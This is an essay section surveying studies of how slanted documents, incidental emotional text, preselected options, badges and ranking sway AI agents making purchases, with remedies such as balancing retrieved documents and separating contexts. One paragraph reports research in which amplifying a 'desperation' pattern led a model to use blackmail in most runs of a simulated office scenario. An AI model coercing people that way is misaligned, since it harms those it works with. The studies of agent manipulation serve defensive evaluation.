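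The pattern didn't hold for newer or larger models either. In a test on 500 questions, four of the six models most often reproduced biased facts from centre articles, and the other two most often reproduced those from right-leaning articles. The evidence that any side has a consistent advantage is weak. There is clearer evidence that models reproduce slanted facts at all, since Llama-2-7B reproduced 55% to 60% of them on the full benchmark, depending on the side.

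### Why less biased answers were shorter

Lai and colleagues tried four ways of reducing the slant, testing each on one or both of two small models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B. Two were prompts, one asking for neutrality and the other explaining left, centre and right reporting and asking for balance. The other two methods trained the model on pairs of more and less biased answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model to favour the less biased answer in each pair. The other method trains a separate model to score answers, then trains the original model to produce answers that score highly.

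All four reduced the proportion of biased facts in the answers, but they also reduced *coverage*, the percentage of shared and neutral facts that the answers included. The effect was strongest with DPO. In Llama-2-7B, biased facts fell from 7.9% to 2.6% of the answer, while coverage fell from 45% to 23%. In Qwen2-7B, coverage fell from 54% to 21%.

The training pairs probably explain this. They rewarded answers for containing fewer biased facts but not for keeping the neutral ones, and the easiest way to avoid biased facts is to include fewer facts overall. A deployer who measured only the proportion of biased facts would count this as a success, even if the answers had become much less useful.

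After DPO, both models reproduced a larger average share of each side's biased facts than before, which is hard to reconcile with their answers being shorter and containing a smaller proportion of those facts. Averaging over questions with different numbers of biased facts may explain some of the mismatch, but the figures for each side should still be treated with caution.

PoliFrameQA measures answers, not actions. An agent could repeat a slanted fact without changing its decision, or act on the fact and leave it out of its answer. The benchmark also always supplies one article from each side, so it doesn't test what happens when retrieval misses one side.

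### Balancing the documents

The most direct remedy for one-sided selection is to change which documents the model receives. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests such a remedy on 210 controversial questions, in a setting where someone has deliberately skewed the document collection by adding accurate but one-sided material. Software between the retrieval system and the model uses a small classifier to label each of the top 20 documents as for, against or neutral, then passes on two for, two against and one neutral. If one kind is missing, the software searches down to the 50th result. If it still can't fill the quota, it uses the highest-ranked documents that remain.

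Another model labelled each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1), and the researchers averaged the labels over all the questions. The table shows these averages when added one-sided documents made up 18.9% of the relevant argumentative documents on a typical topic. The prompt warned the answering model that its material might be imbalanced and told it to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally.

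| Method | Additions in favour | Additions against |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Prompt only | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balanced documents only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Both | +0.024 | +0.019 |

Balancing produced most of the improvement. The prompt alone helped much less, which fits the failure of Usman's warning. With both remedies, the average also moved close to zero in four other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Llama-4-Maverick. But an average near zero doesn't prove that each answer was balanced, because strong answers on opposite sides would cancel out.

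Varied documents are not necessarily balanced, because five documents can make quite different arguments for the same side. Yang and colleagues compared their quota with a standard method that avoids documents with similar content. The standard method selected fewer of the added documents than the quota did, yet when those documents opposed the proposal, the resulting answers leaned further against it, averaging −0.148 compared with +0.038 for the quota.

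Yang and colleagues also ran the full method on a collection without the added documents. On five-point scales, GPT-5.4 rated the answers' coverage of arguments at 4.5, up from 4.0, and their relevance slightly higher, with almost no change in accuracy. Two people who rated 50 of the answer pairs also preferred the balanced versions. The classifier took under a tenth of a second to label 20 documents on a graphics processor. Its mistakes were mostly between "for" and "against", and it mislabelled at least one of the five chosen documents in roughly a quarter of the questions. On those questions, the full method still left little slant on average.

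The quota suits questions on which both sides have a reasonable case, and Yang and colleagues tested only such questions. On other questions, it can hide evidence. If 90 of 100 genuine reviews favour Birch, an agent that sees two favouring each supplier can't tell that most buyers prefer Birch. A random sample of the reviews would serve the purchasing manager better. The quota also can't supply arguments that are missing from the collection.

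Deployers shouldn't assume that a balanced dossier has no effect on a decision. In Usman's experiment, a dossier with 20 posts for each side and five neutral ones moved the models' decisions an average of .12 to .48 away from their no-document decisions on the three-option scale, though some movement is reasonable.

Models can also give a one-sided verdict when the evidence is mixed. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four current models claims to check, with evidence attached. They could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. On 150 claims that a public dataset labels as having conflicting evidence, the models chose "supports" or "refutes" 21% to 48% of the time, depending on the model. The prompt included an instruction not to do this and three examples of the "conflicting" answer.

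One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models chose "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96. Xu then asked two of the four models, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence was mixed. They identified the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where they had earlier picked a side.

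The exact rates are uncertain because Xu couldn't complete an independent check of the dataset's labels. The models also picked a side about as often when the evidence was insufficient, so they may be generally reluctant to withhold a verdict. Either way, a harness that refers a purchase to the manager only when the model reports a conflict would miss some conflicts. Asking the model separately whether the evidence is mixed would catch more of them.

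## Emotional text that has nothing to do with the task

The tribute to a colleague at the top of the reliability report contains no information about pumps, so an agent that changes its choice because of the tribute has made an error. Praise and one-sided reviews, by contrast, can contain some information about the agent's options.

Emotional text is sometimes relevant to a decision. A furious review from a factory whose new pump flooded the floor is evidence about the pump. It is harder to defend being swayed by *incidental* emotion, the psychologists' term for a feeling that comes from something unrelated to the decision. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, summarise human experiments in which incidental fear made people take fewer risks and anger made them take more. But Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, found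 in shoppers' purchase records that stress and worry were associated with better decisions about frequent purchases, though this doesn't prove that worry was the cause.

### An emotional sentence before a question

The simplest experiment puts an emotional sentence in front of a question and checks whether the answers get worse. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, tested six emotions on six sets of questions, with subjects ranging from school mathematics to medicine and social situations. GPT-4o wrote the short emotional sentences, such as "I feel like crying over this mess", and the questions themselves stayed the same.

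Most of the effects were tiny. On the mathematics problems, four models scored 94% to 95% without any emotional text. No emotional sentence lowered a model's score by more than 1.8 percentage points, whether it came before, inside or after the problem. Rewording the problem itself lowered scores more, by 1.3 to 7.8 points. A tester who rewrites a whole document to make it sound sad could therefore mistake the effect of the rewriting for an effect of sadness. Adding a separate emotional passage and leaving the rest of the document unchanged is safer.

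On medical exam questions, accuracy barely changed between "I am happy" and "I am extremely happy", or between the milder and stronger versions of the other five emotions. Sentences written by people had much the same effect as those written by GPT-4o. Results varied more on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a small program to choose the best of the six emotions for each question. It gave more reliable gains than any fixed emotion did on average, which they take as evidence that emotional wording carries a weak but usable signal. But they didn't give the program six neutral sentences to choose from, so some of the gain may come from having a choice of wordings.

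These questions have correct answers, so a model that knows the answer is hard to sway. The choice between Alder and Birch is closer, and some older evidence suggests that emotional text can affect judgments without a clear correct answer. *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias* (2023) reports that anxiety-inducing prompts made GPT-3.5 try out more options in a decision task. On a test of biases such as racism and ageism, they also made its answers more prejudiced than happiness-inducing prompts did. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and neither task resembles choosing a supplier.

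### A gambling game with an angry beginning

An agent makes many decisions in a row and sees the results of some of them. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game that psychologists have used since 1994.

The player starts with a loan of $2,000 and repeatedly picks a card from one of four decks. Each card pays $100 in decks A and B and $50 in C and D, but some cards also carry a penalty. The penalties in A and B are large enough to make those decks worse in the long run, which the player has to work out from the wins and losses. The standard score is the number of picks from the good decks minus the number from the bad ones, so moving one pick from a bad deck to a good one raises the score by 2.

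Before the game, the model wrote a scene of about 100 words meant to provoke a particular emotion without naming it. One angry scene describes a friend who loses a job after months of hard work while the rest of the team watches in silence. The researchers then placed the scene in the conversation as the model's own answer to the question "How are you feeling right now?", where it stayed throughout the game. Three people who read 80 of the scenes identified the intended emotion about 95% of the time. This confirms that the text was emotional, but not that it put the model into any emotional state.

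Ho and colleagues tested four fairly small open models with three kinds of agent. The Query agent received a list of past results before each pick, the ReAct agent wrote brief reasoning for each pick, and the Reflexion agent kept a running note of lessons. Each pairing of model and agent played 18 games with an angry scene and 18 without one. The table shows how much the angry scene changed the average profit, in percentage points of the original loan.

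| Model | Query | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | +4.7 | +5.6 | −3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | −4.4 | −18.2 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −13.2 | −0.4 | −6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −12.2 | −5.3 | −19.6 |

Only the −18.2 is statistically significant. Across the study's four measures, two of 48 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. Ho and colleagues conclude that induced emotion has no stable average effect on these agents.

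That is a fair conclusion, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. Ten of the twelve combinations made less money after the angry scene. If anger made no difference and the combinations were independent, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. That figure is only a rough guide, because the combinations shared the same sets of payoffs and so weren't fully independent. Across the twelve, the score over the first 40 rounds fell by an average of about 2 points, equivalent to moving one pick from a good deck to a bad one.

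The experiment would usually have missed an effect of that size. For the Reflexion agents, it could reliably detect only a change of about three or four picks in a block of 20.

### When anger did seem to matter

Ho and colleagues found no general pattern, so they looked for effects in particular circumstances. With GPT-oss-20b and the Reflexion agent, anger seemed to make it harder to recover from a bad start. When the first 20 rounds had gone badly, the agent improved less in the next 20 if it had begun with an angry scene. Qwen3-4B showed a weaker version of the same pattern, and the other models didn't clearly show it.

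Angry scenes also affected how soon some agents settled on a deck, measured as the first time they picked the same deck three times in a row. After an angry scene, the Query agent settled about 11 rounds earlier when it ran on Qwen2.5-7B, but later when it ran on GPT-oss-20b. Neither change led to reliably better or worse picks afterwards.

The researchers looked for these effects after the main result was null, so the effects are better treated as ideas for the next experiment than as findings. If they replicate, they would matter for purchasing, because an agent that settled on Birch after two good deliveries and reacted slowly when the third was late would cost its deployer money, even if its first choice had been sensible.

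The neutral agents played the game without a scene, so any difference could come from having an extra story in the context, whatever its mood. A dull 100-word scene, such as one about waiting for a bus, would have separated the effect of the mood from the effect of the extra story.

### Telling a reasoning model to be afraid

Tak and colleagues found much larger effects. In one test, a model chose between a guaranteed sum and a gamble, such as $50 for sure or a 40% chance of $144. The gamble pays $57.60 on average, so a player who cares only about average winnings should take it. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B switched from the guaranteed sum to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble began to pay more on average.

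The researchers then added a prompt telling the model to pretend to be a person feeling a certain emotion. After a fear prompt, the model almost never gambled, however good the odds, and a prompt for mild fear had the same effect. After an anger prompt, it took gambles that paid less on average than the sure sum. In another test, the model could accept or refuse coin flips with a possible gain and a possible loss, each between $5 and $14. With the fear prompt, it refused every flip, even when the possible gain was much larger than the possible loss.

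Without emotional prompts, models that reasoned before answering made more consistent choices and paid more attention to the odds. But reasoning also increased the effect of emotional prompts. Models that answered straight away often ignored the odds and responded only weakly or erratically to the emotion.

The models' written reasoning suggests why. In one example, Qwen3-4B had to choose between saving one life for certain and an option that would save either three lives or five, which is better whatever happens. The model correctly calculated that the second option would save 3.5 lives on average, then wrote that the user had told it to "pretend to be in fear, so the answer should reflect that", and chose to save one.

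The model followed an instruction by reasoning about how a frightened person would behave and then acting that way. The fear prompt therefore falls outside benign framing. A tribute in a trade report doesn't ask its reader to pretend to grieve, and the same reasoning ability might help a model notice that the tribute is irrelevant. Tak and colleagues didn't test this, though they suggest trying less conspicuous emotional material. In people, incidental emotions have more influence when their source isn't obvious.

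The difference in instructions probably explains much of why the two studies' results differ. Ho and colleagues' agents had an emotional scene in their context, but the game's instructions told them to maximise their points and avoid the bad decks. They also saw the result of every pick, so a poor early choice soon showed up as a loss. Tak and colleagues' models were told to act out an emotion, often had no stated goal in their gambling questions, and never learned how a gamble turned out. Neither experiment covers the situation of a purchasing agent, which usually has a goal but may wait weeks to find out whether a pump was a good buy.

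### Large effects on a small scale

Tak and colleagues summarise their results as *standardised* effects, measured in standard deviations like the d values for nudges and defaults. Many studies of models do this to compare results across tasks and with experiments on people. The comparison with people can mislead, because people differ from one another far more than runs of the same model do.

Suppose a purchasing agent's spending on a certain order has a standard deviation of €2, and it spends €4 more after reading a sad email. The standardised effect is 2.0, about three times the average effect of defaults on people, but the company has lost only €4. If human buyers' spending on the same order had a standard deviation of €200, a €4 increase would be a standardised effect of 0.02, too small to notice.

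The agent's €4 change is real and might be worth preventing over thousands of orders. But the figure of 2.0 shows only that the change is easy to detect. A deployer needs to know its size in euros, late deliveries or wrong choices to judge whether it matters.

### Whether the model feels anything

None of these experiments shows that a model feels fear, anger or anything else. Human writing contains many descriptions of frightened people avoiding risks, and a model trained on it can reproduce that pattern without being frightened. In an earlier experiment reported by Fortune, researchers raised ChatGPT's "anxiety" by giving it accounts of car accidents and natural disasters, then lowered it with breathing exercises and guided meditations. The study's first author, the neuroscientist Ziv Ben-Zion, said that AI models don't experience human emotions.

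Models seem to represent emotional concepts internally. Researchers at Anthropic found 171 patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to concepts such as desperation and calm. When they strengthened the "desperate" pattern and suppressed the "calm" one, the model used blackmail in 72% of runs of a simulated office scenario, up from 22%. Doing the reverse reduced the rate to zero.

The Anthropic researchers call these patterns "functional emotions" but don't claim that Claude feels emotions. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think even that term goes too far. Fear in people narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and Goldenberg and Gross see no comparable set of changes in Claude. They think the patterns are closer to learned representations of what emotion words mean. *Functional Emotion Without Character*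 (2026) likewise says the evidence concerns "emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions".

These patterns respond to the text in the context and can affect what the model does, so a distressing email could plausibly influence an agent's unrelated purchase. But the researchers changed the patterns directly, and an email may change them much less. The same caution applies to *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, in which Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to imitate different emotional states and found that the effects built up over an agent's successive steps.

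Claude also has separate representations for the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's. A stranger's grief in a report might therefore influence it less than the scenes in the gambling experiment, which the model had written as its own feelings. The separation may be incomplete, though, because the representations of the current speaker's emotions overlap with those that come from stories about other people.

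### Keeping unrelated jobs apart

Suppose the pump manufacturer uses one agent for its whole inbox. In the morning, the agent answers a letter from the widow of a long-standing customer and several angry complaints about a cancelled training course. In the afternoon, the purchasing manager asks it to order 200 pumps. If the harness keeps everything in one conversation, the letter and the complaints are still in the context when the agent compares Alder and Birch.

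The evidence gives little reason to expect a large effect. But the letter can't improve the decision either, so the deployer loses nothing by leaving it out. The simplest way is to start a new context for each unrelated job. The purchasing context would contain the manager's request, the supplier documents and the order form, but not the morning's correspondence. This works whether or not the model is susceptible to emotional text, whereas an instruction to ignore the letter relies on the model to do so. Separate contexts would also keep out other irrelevant material, such as images unrelated to an investment choice.

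A fresh context helps only if the harness doesn't carry the old material into it through saved notes or summaries. A note such as "difficult morning, several very upset customers" would bring back some of the emotion. A short form with fields for the item, quantity, budget and deadline would pass on the details needed for the purchase and leave little room for anything else.

The deployer should separate material by relevance rather than remove everything emotional. If one of the angry complaints is about a Birch pump that burst and injured a worker, the purchasing agent needs to know. A filter that deleted distressing messages would hide evidence that ought to change the order. The harness could instead pass on the fact of the accident, with the date, the pump model and a link to the original message. Deciding what is relevant takes judgment, and if a model does this after reading the whole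 inbox, the emotional text could affect its decision. For an expensive order, a person could check what was passed on and what was left out.

---

*Note to the editor, not part of the section: I left out the grocery-shopping study by Ben-Zion and colleagues. The researcher's attempt to open the paper was refused as "not to be used", with an instruction not to look for it elsewhere, and the researcher's question about whether the abstract may still be used has no answer in the material I received. If you confirm that it may, the study belongs before the gambling game, and the comparison between studies will need revising.*

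## Defaults, suggestions and badges on the pages an agent uses

The purchasing agent finishes its job on an order form, and the form's layout can affect the order. A report or review only adds text to the agent's context, but a form can also have a preselected option that stands unless the agent changes it. If Alder is already ticked and the agent presses "submit", the company buys from Alder. Shop pages influence the agent less directly, by listing one product first or giving it a badge.

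Some defaults are easy to miss. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes a subscription form with a box, already ticked, for agreeing to share personal information for advertising. To protect the user's data, an agent has to notice the box and untick it before confirming.

### A game with hidden prizes

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave eight models a game that other researchers had designed for people. The player sees a table with a row for each type of prize and a column for each basket. The table shows how many points each type of prize is worth but hides how many of each a basket contains. The player can reveal these numbers, losing 2 points for each one, and then picks a basket and earns the value of its prizes. The prize values always add up to 30 points and baskets hold five of each prize on average, so a basket picked at random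 is worth about 150 points on average.

In the example from the game's instructions, prize A is worth 23 points and prize B is worth 7. The player spends 6 points to reveal three numbers and learns that Basket 2 has four A prizes, Basket 4 has five A prizes and Basket 3 has three B prizes. The player picks Basket 4, which turns out to hold five A and four B prizes, worth 5 × 23 + 4 × 7 = 143 points. Subtracting the 6 points spent leaves 137.

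In half of the rounds on defaults, the game first offers the basket with the most prizes in total, with a note that this basket pays the most when the prizes are equally valuable. Accepting costs nothing and ends the round. Suppose the default in the example holds 11 prizes. If five are A and six are B, it pays 157 points, 20 more than the player earned by searching. If three are A and eight are B, it pays 125, 12 fewer than searching did. The player can't tell these cases apart without declining the offer and paying to look.

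People chose the basket 88% of the time when it was offered as the default and 51% of the time when it wasn't. When it was offered, GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it about 90% of the time, close to the rate for people. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually declined the offer at first, then often picked the same basket after revealing some numbers.

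Accepting the offer so readily was a good strategy. Four of the models averaged 179.5 points with the offer, compared with 175 for people, and perfect play would have earned about 184. Without the offer, the same four models averaged between 143 and 163 points, and people averaged 161. "Hypersensitive" in the title describes how far the models differed from people, and on defaults that difference didn't lower their scores.

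Suggestions lowered the models' scores. In some rounds, the game began by suggesting a random basket and revealing its largest number for free, with a message such as "Consider basket 5 - it has 6 B prizes!" People took the suggested basket 37% of the time, and the models did so 62% to 99% of the time. People earned about as much with suggestions as without them. GPT-4o had matched people at 171 points when there were no suggestions, but no model averaged more than 159 with them. The instructions gave no reason to think that the suggested basket was better than the others, so following the suggestion this often was an error.

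A third nudge, highlighting, lowered the number of points needed to reveal one randomly chosen prize from 3 to 1. People started with the highlighted prize in 81% of rounds, up from 58%. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 98% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 93%, though most of the models stayed below the human rate. When the highlighted prize wasn't the most valuable one, the models did worse than people. People looked at it less in those rounds, but every model looked at it more than people did.

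Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them rounds that people had played, changed how much the models revealed, but the nudges still affected them. These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and they played with a text table instead of a web page.

### Shopping for groceries with more or less reasoning

In September 2026, Halimeh and colleagues reported an experiment in which six newer models used a browser in a mock online supermarket. The user was planning a meal for friends and asked the agent to choose the product it preferred in each of six categories, such as tomatoes and pasta. Each category showed two products side by side.

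In the default condition, one of the two products was already selected when the page opened. In the social-influence condition, a label presented one product as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. A control group saw neither. The 3,600 agents each shopped once, making 21,600 choices in total. Half of the agents had reasoning switched off, and the other half used a high reasoning setting. The researchers shuffled the positions and varied which product the nudge favoured, so an agent that ignored the nudge would pick the favoured product about half the time.

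In the control group, neither product was favoured, so the researchers designated one of each pair at random for comparison, and agents chose it about half the time. Without reasoning, agents kept the preselected product in 92% of choices and followed the satisfaction label in 96%. With high reasoning, they kept the preselected product less often (86%) and followed the label slightly more often (98%).

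Halimeh and colleagues also report these effects as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 50% is odds of 1 and 96% is odds of 24. Averaged over both reasoning settings, the default multiplied the odds of choosing the favoured product by about 9, and the label multiplied them by about 37. High reasoning roughly halved the odds of keeping the default and raised the odds of following the label by 71%. In absolute terms, that increase is small, with about two choices in every 100 going against the label instead of four.

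The models differed widely. The table gives the estimated share of choices that followed each nudge, with the three larger models first. The label figures for the two Gemini models are calculated from the study's coefficients.

| Model | Default, no reasoning | Default, high reasoning | Label, no reasoning | Label, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% | 98% | 98% |
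| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% | 88% | 91% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% | 83% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | nearly 100% |

Reasoning removed the default's effect on Gemini 3.5 Flash but barely changed its effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average drop across the six models is about 9 percentage points, or about 4 without Gemini 3.5 Flash. The label's effect clearly grew only in GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The larger models already followed the label almost every time, so their rates had little room to rise. Halimeh and colleagues hadn't predicted these differences by model size and treat them as tentative.

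They conclude that reasoning redirects an agent's susceptibility instead of removing it. But the results also fit a more favourable explanation. The preselection contained no information about the tomatoes, while customer satisfaction is a sensible criterion when the user has given no other. An agent that reasoned well would rely less on the preselection and more on the label, as the agents did on average. Raising the price of the labelled product, as in the headphone test, would help to distinguish good judgment from gullibility.

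### Sales lines, prices and ratings

The supermarket experiment tested each cue without giving agents a competing reason to choose the other product. ABxLab, a system that edits web pages before an agent reads them, lets researchers vary several features of a realistic shop. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) used it to run more than 80,000 trials with 17 models. In the main experiments, an agent had two similar products open in separate tabs and had to add one to the cart. The software could add one of ten lines below a product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!"

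The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen. The human results come from 30 participants who made 50 choices each.

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, ratings equal | Added line | Added line, ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +61.8 | +24.5 | +75.5 | +13.4 | +53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +46.7 | +32.5 | +20.4 | +37.2 | +55.9 |
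| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +48.8 | +33.8 | +75.1 | +31.2 | +55.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +64.7 | +30.2 | +93.2 | +1.4 | +9.7 |
| People | +5.0 | +9.4 | not tested | +9.9 | not tested |

A strong response to price or ratings isn't a fault in itself, since choosing the cheaper of two equally rated products is usually sensible. For GPT-5, the added line acted mostly as a tie-breaker, and its effect was four times as large when ratings and prices were equal. The line swayed Claude Sonnet 4 considerably even when ratings and prices differed. Among the people, only the added lines had a statistically significant effect.

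A follow-up experiment found that larger differences in price or rating did little to strengthen the agents' preferences. This suggests that they mostly noticed which product was cheaper and paid less attention to how much cheaper it was. A purchasing agent like that might treat a saving of €5 a pump much like one of €35.

The average effect of the added lines also combines the effects of useful facts and sales pressure. The line with the largest effect called the product the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site. The second-largest effect came from "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which halves the price per item for anyone who needs two. Another line warned that the product couldn't be returned, which a careful buyer should also consider. "This product is a limited edition" gives a buyer much less useful information.

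### Position and badges on a results page

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Columbia, Yale and the company MyCustomAI built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, with random changes to positions, badges, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They then estimated how much each feature affected the choices of three models.

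If all eight products were identical and position didn't matter, a model would choose each one 12.5% of the time. The first two rows of the table, calculated from the study's coefficients, show how far the models would depart from that. The other rows show how one change would affect the share of a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
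|---|---|---|---|
| Best position | 27% (top row, second) | 37% (top row, first) | 20% (top row, third) |
| Worst position | 3% (bottom row, first) | 4% (bottom row, third) | 6% (bottom row, second) |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The models still favoured certain positions when the researchers replaced the page with a ranked list of product data, so the position effects didn't come from the way the models read a screenshot. In the list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first place and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third. The preferences can also change without warning. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, and the official release favoured the top.

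Advertising can still help a seller despite the small penalty for "Sponsored", because sellers usually pay for a better position as well. With Claude Sonnet 4, if a product moved from the bottom row to the top and gained the tag, its odds of being chosen over any given competitor would roughly triple. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two effects would nearly cancel out.

The study also found some plain mistakes. When all the products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the better-rated product in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 15%. GPT-4.1 also failed to choose a slightly cheaper but otherwise identical product about 9% of the time. According to Columbia Business School, some models dismissed such differences as insignificant or attributed them to display errors.

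### Which cues are worth following

Prices, delivery terms and return policies are facts about the purchase. Ratings and satisfaction scores are evidence about quality, though they can be unreliable if few customers responded or the seller chose which responses to show. A "Sponsored" label means that someone paid for the placement, and gives little information about the product.

The value of an "Overall Pick" badge depends on whether the shop bases it on something like returns and complaints or on its own profit margins. In the experiment, the researchers assigned the badge at random, but the agents could not have known that, so it was reasonable for them to give it some weight.

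The size of the agents' response is harder to defend. The researchers estimate that a seller with the badge could raise its price by 92% without selling less to Claude Sonnet 4, by 65% with GPT-4.1 and by 138% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even a 65% increase would add about €267 to the price of a €410 pump. The estimates are rough, because the researchers calculated them from smaller price changes, but only an unusually informative badge would justify an increase close to any of them.

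An option's position on the page and whether it is preselected usually provide the least information. Exceptions include a list sorted by relevance and a box already ticked to reflect the company's own contract.

### Telling the agent what the user wants

Most of these experiments gave the agent no criteria for choosing, so the page could influence the decision more. Cherep, Ma and colleagues tested whether stating the user's preferences would reduce this influence in six of their models. When the prompt said that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of the added lines almost disappeared, while price and ratings still mattered. When it said that the user was on a tight budget, price dominated the choice.

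When a user stated a preference, the agent often ignored everything the user hadn't mentioned. If the purchasing manager says only that money is tight, the agent may ignore late deliveries. Asking for the cheapest supplier with at least 90% of deliveries on time would make both concerns explicit, though the study didn't test instructions with such a threshold.

Stating preferences does less to reduce the effect of position. Allouah and colleagues found that telling models to ignore position barely reduced it. Telling them to prioritise price as well made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" badge, but some of the position effect remained.

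### Changing the page

Removing a preselection is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the model. Without a ticked product, an agent has to choose for itself, as the control group in the supermarket did. A deployer can leave both suppliers unticked on its own order form. On other companies' sites, the harness could clear the selection before the agent reads the page, much as ABxLab already edits pages.

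However, agents do worse when a useful default is cleared. In the basket game, the models averaged 15 to 37 fewer points in rounds without the default. A deployer should therefore keep the defaults it set for good reasons and clear those that come from sellers or unknown sources.

Randomising the order of the options has a more limited benefit. Buecheler and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose the first of two product cards in 56.3% of trials overall, and in about 65% when the added text had little effect. Shuffling the cards stops either product from gaining an advantage on average, but position can still decide each choice. A model that always chose the first card would appear balanced because it would choose each product half the time. Over 1,000 pump orders, shuffling would keep the form from systematically favouring Alder or Birch, but it wouldn't make any single order better. It would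 also discard any information in a sensible ranking.

Position matters less when the options are easy to compare. When two cards differed only in price, being first offset a price increase of at most 3.2% for price-sensitive models. On the Columbia and Yale researchers' more varied page, moving up a row offset roughly a doubling of price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. Showing the agent a short table with the same facts about every supplier might help more than shuffling, though neither study tested this.

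*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that some models neglected products in the middle of a list, and that higher reasoning effort reduced this neglect in every model that showed it. Together with the supermarket results, this suggests that a higher reasoning setting is worth trying on pages with long lists or preselected options. It is less likely to help with badges and satisfaction labels.

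Real pages often combine several of these cues. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), some manipulative designs that never worked on their own did work in certain combinations. An agent that reliably unticks a box on a plain form could therefore still leave it ticked on a page that also has a badge and a countdown. In the same study, the agent software that best resisted manipulative designs varied from model to model.

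## How a document's slant passes from reading to choice

Most experiments on framing compare what a model reads with what it chooses, but an agent may take several steps in between. The purchasing agent may condense the reliability report into a note and estimate how reliable each supplier is before it picks one and explains the choice to the manager. Researchers have studied these steps in separate experiments with different models, and none of the experiments follows a single slanted document through all of them.

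### What happens to the slant in a summary

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models change the tone of a text when they summarise it. Four models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases.

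The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini, all old or small by current standards. On the reviews, Phi-3-mini changed the tone 34.5% of the time and the other three about 15%. Labelling mistakes by GPT-4o-mini would also count as changes, so part of the total may be noise.

Few summaries reversed the tone completely, at most 4% for any model on the reviews and under 1% on the interviews. Almost all the other changes were to or from neutral. On the reviews, about 15% of summaries on average made a positive or negative review neutral, and under 3% made a neutral review positive or negative. On the interviews, the figures were about 13% and 10%.

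A summary could therefore remove the slant from a report or add slant to a neutral one. Removing it isn't always an improvement. If a review is negative because the pump leaked, a neutral summary may not mention the leak.

Position within the document mattered a little too. In about 6% of cases, the summary was clearly more similar to the first third of the text than to the middle third. Some of this is reasonable, since writers often put the main point first, but a summary of a report that opens with Birch's strengths could leave out the complaints that come later. One of the more successful remedies was to summarise the beginning, middle and end separately and give each about the same space. Alessa and colleagues didn't test whether any of the remedies would change a decision.

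### A stock, a bond and a picture

An agent forms an estimate and then makes a choice. Zheng (2026) measured the two separately in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, using an investment game that other researchers had designed for people.

The game has six rounds. In each round, the model chooses between a bond, which always pays $3, and a stock, which either gains or loses $10. A good stock has a 75% chance of gaining $10, and a bad stock has a 25% chance. The computer picks a good or bad stock at random before the first round and keeps it for all six. The model sees the stock's result every round, even if it chose the bond, so it never needs to buy the stock to learn about it.

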